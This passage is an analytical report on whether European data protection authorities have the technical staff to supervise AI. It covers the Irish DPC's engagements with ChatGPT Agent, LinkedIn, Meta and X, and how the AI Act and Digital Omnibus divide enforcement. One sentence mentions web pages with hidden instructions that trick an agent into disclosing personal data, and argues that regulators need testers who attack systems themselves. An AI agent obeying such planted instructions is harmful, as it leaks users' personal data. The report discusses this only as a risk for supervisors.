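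A head count does not measure competence either. "Technical background" covers a network administrator as well as a specialist in machine learning, and five people who know about network security may be of little help with a credit-scoring algorithm. Austria's authority had no staff with a technical background, but it could hire consultants. A count also does not show whether the lawyers in charge of a case consult the engineers. A very low number is more informative than a high one, because two specialists cannot know every technology a national authority has to supervise, while thirty may still lack the skill that a particular case requires.

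### How much the agreement is worth

The survey, the interviews, the EDPB's questionnaires and Brave's count all point to a shortage of technical expertise. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all four got their information from DPAs, and three relied on the DPAs' opinions. If DPAs overstate their needs to get bigger budgets, they can do so in an interview as easily as on a form, so repeating the question does not remove that bias.

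The agreement is more convincing where the evidence is specific. A specialist's resignation is hard to invent, and anyone can check a staff list. Reports from different countries that companies hired specialists whom DPAs had trained are also more credible than a general complaint about budgets. There is thus good evidence that most national DPAs had few technologists in 2020 and that many struggled to keep them. However, nobody in these studies tested the technologists or examined the quality of their decisions, so the studies cannot establish how well they did their work.

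### What authorities have built since

Much of what the panel in Brussels wanted in 2016 now exists in some form. In 2019 the EDPB started a secondment programme for authorities to exchange staff for short periods. It stopped during the pandemic and resumed as a pilot in 2022. Interviewees, notably from smaller member states, told FRA that it was a good way to learn from more experienced DPAs. The proposed centre for lending experts was similar, but it would have sent specialists to solve cases rather than staff to learn.

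The EDPB's Support Pool of Experts is closer to the panel's idea. The pool offers DPAs specialists and shared tools to help them supervise organisations and enforce the law better, according to an EDPB note that Europrivacy republished. Outside contractors write at least some of its reports, and the EDPB does not necessarily share their views. Unlike the proposed centre, the pool can therefore add to the expertise available to DPAs, but DPAs that use it must rely on outsiders, which most authorities did not want to do in 2015.

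Brave had called for a more ambitious measure, a permanent unit of technical investigators in the EDPB's secretariat. The secretariat's tasks, as listed in the EDPB's latest annual report, are still mainly to draft guidelines and decisions, run the IT systems DPAs use to communicate, and organise meetings, of which there were more than 500 in 2025.

Some authorities have also made foresight a permanent job. Poland, which had two technical specialists in Brave's count, set up a Department of New Technologies with its own staff, who follow new developments, write opinions on them and advise other departments. The work no longer depends on who happens to be interested, which was the problem Barnard-Wills described. The EDPS publishes foresight reports on emerging technologies, and its *Technology Monitoring* calls proactive monitoring "a necessity for data protection authorities". Smaller DPAs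 can read such reports for free, though they still need someone who can apply them to a case.

DPAs can learn directly from developers through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product in a controlled environment while the regulator watches and advises. Several of FRA's interviewees wanted more time and money for this, and FRA recommended it. The regulator sees a system before it reaches the public and can ask the people who built it to explain it. But companies that volunteer for a sandbox are probably more careful than average, so a DPA may learn little there about the ones it most needs to investigate.

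Very little is known about whether any of this has worked. FRA collected examples of good practice to spread them, but did not analyse or test them. Interviewees liked the exchanges, but at the time some still spoke of the expert pool's potential rather than its results. In its 2025 questionnaire on law enforcement, the Commission asked whether DPAs had used the pool and provided a box for details, but did not ask whether the pool had improved their work.

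Denmark's DPA reorganised how it handled complaints and, by its own account, cut processing times from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. It used the time it saved for advice and other preventive work. This is one of the few examples with figures from before and after a change, and the change had nothing to do with technology. If an authority's few engineers are busy with minor complaints, a similar reorganisation might help as much as hiring another engineer.

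## What the record of supervising AI shows

Soon after Raab and Székely's survey appeared, the legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) cited it twice in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. He was writing for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, about how AI can discriminate and what equality bodies, the public offices that combat discrimination, should do about it. He cited the survey once to support the point that technical expertise matters to DPAs and once to support the statement that many of them have "some technical expertise in house".

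That statement is true, but the survey did not count technologists, so Brave's head count two years later is better evidence for it. Neither citation concerns DPAs' knowledge of AI, and the survey contains little on that subject beyond one respondent's remark about deep learning.

Zuiderveen Borgesius advised equality bodies to bring in computer scientists, permanently or for a single project, and to exchange knowledge with DPAs. He thought these people need not be AI specialists, since comparing a system's inputs with its outputs often exposes a problem. He gave the example of a British medical school that used a computer program to sort applications in the 1980s. The program learned from earlier admissions, in which the selectors had apparently favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and it reproduced their bias. An investigator could have found this by comparing the applications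 with the results, without reading any code.

A full audit is harder. He warned that it takes "considerable expertise", that trade secrets can obstruct it, and that code alone often reveals little, because a system's effects depend on the people and data involved when it is used. An authority can hire outside experts to provide some of this skill. The Belgian DPA, for example, had researchers from the University of Leuven examine how Facebook tracks people.

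### One AI system, from first notice to launch

Many of the world's largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish DPA, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), supervises them on behalf of the whole EU. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the regulator's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a table. The case helps show which parts of a supervisor's work require technical knowledge.

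A DPA first has to learn that a system exists. This was easy with ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI told the DPC about its plans in February 2025, five months before the launch in the EU. When nobody volunteers the information, the regulator has to look for it. The DPC did this with Irish supermarkets and convenience stores, and found that some were introducing or assessing AI to process images in shops and supply chains. A questionnaire can uncover such uses if its writer knows which technologies to ask about.

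The DPC next read OpenAI's impact assessment and other documents, then asked for a technical demonstration of the agent's back end so that it could see the safeguards OpenAI had described. Expertise probably mattered most at this point in the case, because someone had to realise that the documents were not enough and know what to ask for instead.

But a demonstration by the developer shows only how a product behaves when its makers operate it. Many of an agent's risks come from elsewhere, such as a web page with hidden instructions that trick the agent into disclosing personal data. A regulator needs people who can attack the system themselves to look for such failures. The DPC does not mention any test of its own in its account of the case.

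A DPA may also have to examine the data and the model. This matters most when a company trains a model on its users' data, as LinkedIn and Meta planned to do. LinkedIn agreed to use less data than it had proposed, to exclude members under 18 more reliably, and to filter out potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including trade union content. A lawyer can decide that trade union content needs protection, but someone has to run the filter on samples and count what it misses to find out whether it works.

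Judging lawfulness is mainly legal work, but it depends on technical facts. Companies often justify training by citing their "legitimate interests", a GDPR ground that applies only if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. Necessity depends partly on whether the company could train a comparable model with less personal data, which is a question for an engineer.

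Finally, the DPA has to check that the remedy works. OpenAI's published changes were a revised help page, a link to it, and notices telling people to monitor an agent to which they had given significant authority. Anyone can check this information by reading it, but the DPC mostly asks companies to evaluate their own technical safeguards. Meta, for example, had to report on a facial recognition tool that detects fraudulent advertisements featuring celebrities. In its summary of Meta's evaluation, the DPC mentions positive feedback from public figures but gives no error rates.

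### About 180 AI products in five years

In September 2026 the DPC published a longer account of this work (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services, including large language models (the technology behind chatbots), recommender systems, facial recognition, age checks and agents. The companies included Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The number of these engagements grew significantly, partly because of generative AI.

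Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, gave more detail at a conference in Dublin that May. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* says that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with data controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that. Generative AI therefore made up about a fifth of all such engagement, although the DPC also has to deal with hospitals, schools and sports clubs.

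The supervision is voluntary. In the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the regulator calls it a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which it tries to influence a product's design before any processing of personal data begins. It is separate from formal inquiries, and most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations. Four cases from the 2025 annual report show what companies did in response:

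| Product | Changes after the DPC's intervention | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn: training AI on members' data | Less data from a reduced period, filters, better exclusion of minors, clearer notices | Company report within five months of the start |
| Meta: training AI on adults' public posts | Longer notice, easier objection form, de-identification and filters | Company report after a training run |
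| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | Clearer warnings and help pages | Monitoring |
| Etsy: customer support chatbot | Link to a help article, retention periods in the privacy policy | Monitoring |

These are real improvements, and the DPC obtained them before or around launch, when changes are easiest to make. But the DPC wrote that it had not "approved or found compliant" the training by Meta or LinkedIn. Meta's report is also due only after a training run with European data, and removing someone's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting a row in a database.

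Transparency was the most prominent issue. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that 72% of the supervision team's "decisions" involved it, though these were evidently recommendations, not formal rulings. Some companies gave reasons for saying little, such as the risk that criminals could evade a fraud detector if they knew how it worked. The DPC replied that a company must explain the processing beforehand even if it also explains it afterwards.

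Companies may be worst at transparency, but missing information is also the easiest fault to find in documents. An authority can count only the problems it recognises, which also limits the survey's figures on investigations. The 72% is therefore poor evidence of how often AI products had deeper technical faults.

The DPC's record is evidence against the suspicion that regulators favour early action but don't practise it. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, gives a total of 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, of which 498 concerned multinational technology companies. The DPC initiated 57% of these and the companies 43%. The DPC is therefore not just waiting for complaints, although starting a conversation commits it to much less than opening an investigation.

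The most recent example is from 4 December 2026. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) reports in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' agents could read. This would also have affected the people those users were messaging, who may not know that an agent is involved. The DPC told the companies that the training would breach the GDPR, and they promised not to do it.

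This is a more substantial result than a clearer help page, but it is also a promise about what happens inside the companies' training systems. The DPC did not name the companies or explain how it would verify their compliance. Unless it had access to those systems and employed staff who could trace where training data come from, it would largely have to rely on what the companies told it.

### Courts, critics and complaints

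The DPC was describing its own work in the September report, and it has an interest in showing that friendly engagement succeeds. Its dispute with X, formerly Twitter, is a better test because X did not settle it through recommendations. In 2024 the DPC went to court over the use of personal data to train X's AI model, Grok. The case ended with an undertaking by X and the deletion of data, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*.

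The court action had a concrete result but did not settle whether training Grok on Europeans' data was lawful. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into that in the second quarter of 2025, and the inquiry was still under way when Arthur Cox summarised the annual report. None of the four large inquiries the DPC concluded in 2025 was about training a generative model, though one concerned the Irish government's use of facial matching for its Public Services Card.

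Critics of the DPC have long complained that it is too lenient. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that the EDPB had overruled 75% of the DPC's decisions in cross-border cases over five years, each time demanding tougher enforcement. The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023) reported that the EDPB had done this to only one other country, in one case.

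The figure is serious, but it doesn't measure technical competence, because a regulator can understand a system perfectly and still propose too weak a penalty. The figure also predates nearly all of the DPC's work on generative AI. In 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of user data to China, and this time the other European authorities agreed with its decision.

The DPC's workload may be a bigger threat to its supervision of AI. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. These figures include requests for advice, although the commissioners describe the increase as a 45% rise in complaints. AI has added to the workload by giving the DPC more products to supervise and by making complaint files longer and more complex, because many people used it to write their complaints.

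The DPC's staff has also grown, from 213 in early 2024 (Euronews, 2025) to 295 at the end of 2025, an increase of 38% in about two years. But its budget for 2025 rose by only about €1 million, to €29 million, and the DPC does not say how many of the new employees are technologists.

### What the AI Act adds

So far the DPC has supervised AI under the GDPR. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, gives some DPAs a second role. It sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing, recruitment and credit scoring, and each country must appoint market surveillance authorities to enforce these requirements.

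For most high-risk systems, governments can choose which regulator to appoint. Article 74(8), as adopted in 2024, requires them to appoint a DPA, or another body that meets the same conditions, including independence, for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the administration of justice, and democratic processes, and for biometric systems used for such purposes. The EDPS has the equivalent role for the EU's own institutions. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its new AI Unit has mapped the use of AI in these institutions and found that the institutions increasingly rely on generative AI and off-the-shelf products.

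The AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entitles market surveillance authorities to access a system's documentation and the data the provider used to train, validate and test it, remotely if necessary. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and if tests and audits based on the data and documentation have failed or proved insufficient. An authority without staff who can run those tests will struggle to justify a request for the code.

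Many governments were slow to choose their authorities. In May 2025, three months before the deadline, it was still unclear in at least half of the 27 member states which body would oversee AI, according to Euronews. That count doesn't show how many would eventually choose a DPA. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has some functions under the Act, but its *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?* refers to "forthcoming legislation" for the commission's powers of supervision and enforcement.

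The Netherlands had already widened its DPA's role in 2023, when the authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms among the country's regulators. Coordination is useful because a hospital inspector and a financial regulator may face similar software. It is also demanding for an office that had four technical specialists in Brave's 2020 count.

### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Office

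A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of this work. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendment took effect on 27 July and that the delay covers stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement. The rules for these systems will apply 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products 12 months later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The start date for stand-alone systems moves from August 2026 to December 2027. DPAs have more time to recruit, but until then there will be no record of how well they enforce the Act's high-risk rules.

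The Omnibus also moved power from national regulators to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Under the amended Article 75, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT Agent is an example of the first kind, since OpenAI develops both the product and the models. The AI Office would enforce the Act for it, though the DPC can still supervise it under the GDPR.

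The exceptions include systems used in the administration of justice and those that police or border authorities provide themselves. The second exception, as worded, seems not to cover a policing tool from a company that built both the tool and its underlying model. The AI Office would then supervise the company, a national authority, possibly a DPA, would supervise the police force that used the tool, and each supervisor would need information that the other held.

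In *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, published in July 2026, Mazur found that enforcement of the Act against general-purpose AI relies primarily on the AI Office. She also found that no provision directly ensures that the Office and DPAs tell each other when they open proceedings, so they could reach inconsistent decisions about the same model. She suggests making notification mandatory. Otherwise, cooperation may depend on the general duty of EU and national bodies to cooperate sincerely, and on how the Court of Justice interprets that duty.

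The amended text supports her concern. The AI Office must inform the market surveillance authority of the country concerned before it inspects a company, and must send that authority a copy of any request for information. A DPA receives these notices only if its government has appointed it as a market surveillance authority. The AI Office may also use the information it collects under its new investigative powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which seems to rule out giving it to a DPA as evidence for a GDPR case. The DPA might then have to repeat the technical work.

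The AI Office may also appoint experts and investigative teams from national authorities, if those authorities agree. DPAs, which are short of staff, would have to give some up, as they would in the exchange of experts that the Brussels panel proposed in 2016.

### Do DPAs already have the expertise?

The EDPB argued in July 2024 that governments should give its members the new role. Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities* quotes the EDPB's statement that they "already have experience and expertise" in how AI affects fundamental rights. The EDPB's deputy chair, Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou, called them "ideally suited" because they are independent and deeply understand AI's risks, according to heise online's *AI Act*.

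The statement is hard to reconcile with FRA's interviews, which ended only a year earlier and in which most DPA staff felt unprepared for AI. The DPC's work shows that it had a good deal of experience by 2025, but Ireland is unusual because so many technology companies are based there. The DPC's experience with chatbots and social networks is also of limited use for checking a police force's facial recognition system.

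The EDPB could reply that it was claiming expertise in fundamental rights, not in machine learning. That narrower claim is more plausible, since DPAs have spent decades judging whether governments and companies intrude too far into people's lives. But the Act requires more than expertise in rights, because someone has to examine the training data and test the system before anyone can judge its effect on rights.

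Governments also had to compare DPAs with the available alternatives. heise online reported that some experts in Germany preferred the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, and later a separate federal authority for digital matters. They wanted supervision to be uniform across the country, which is difficult when the federal government and the states have separate DPAs. Such an agency may find it easier to hire engineers, but it has less experience of supervising the police. For the systems in Article 74(8), where the state is often the user and independence matters most, the case for DPAs is fairly strong even if their technical knowledge is limited.

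Even if there is a good case for giving DPAs the job, they may not be able to do it with their present staff. The shortage of resources that the EDPB reported in January 2026 concerned law enforcement, where Article 74(8) would give DPAs more to do. If Malta's authority also had to supervise police AI, its three staff in this field, or new hires, would need to be ready by December 2027 to examine training data and test models.
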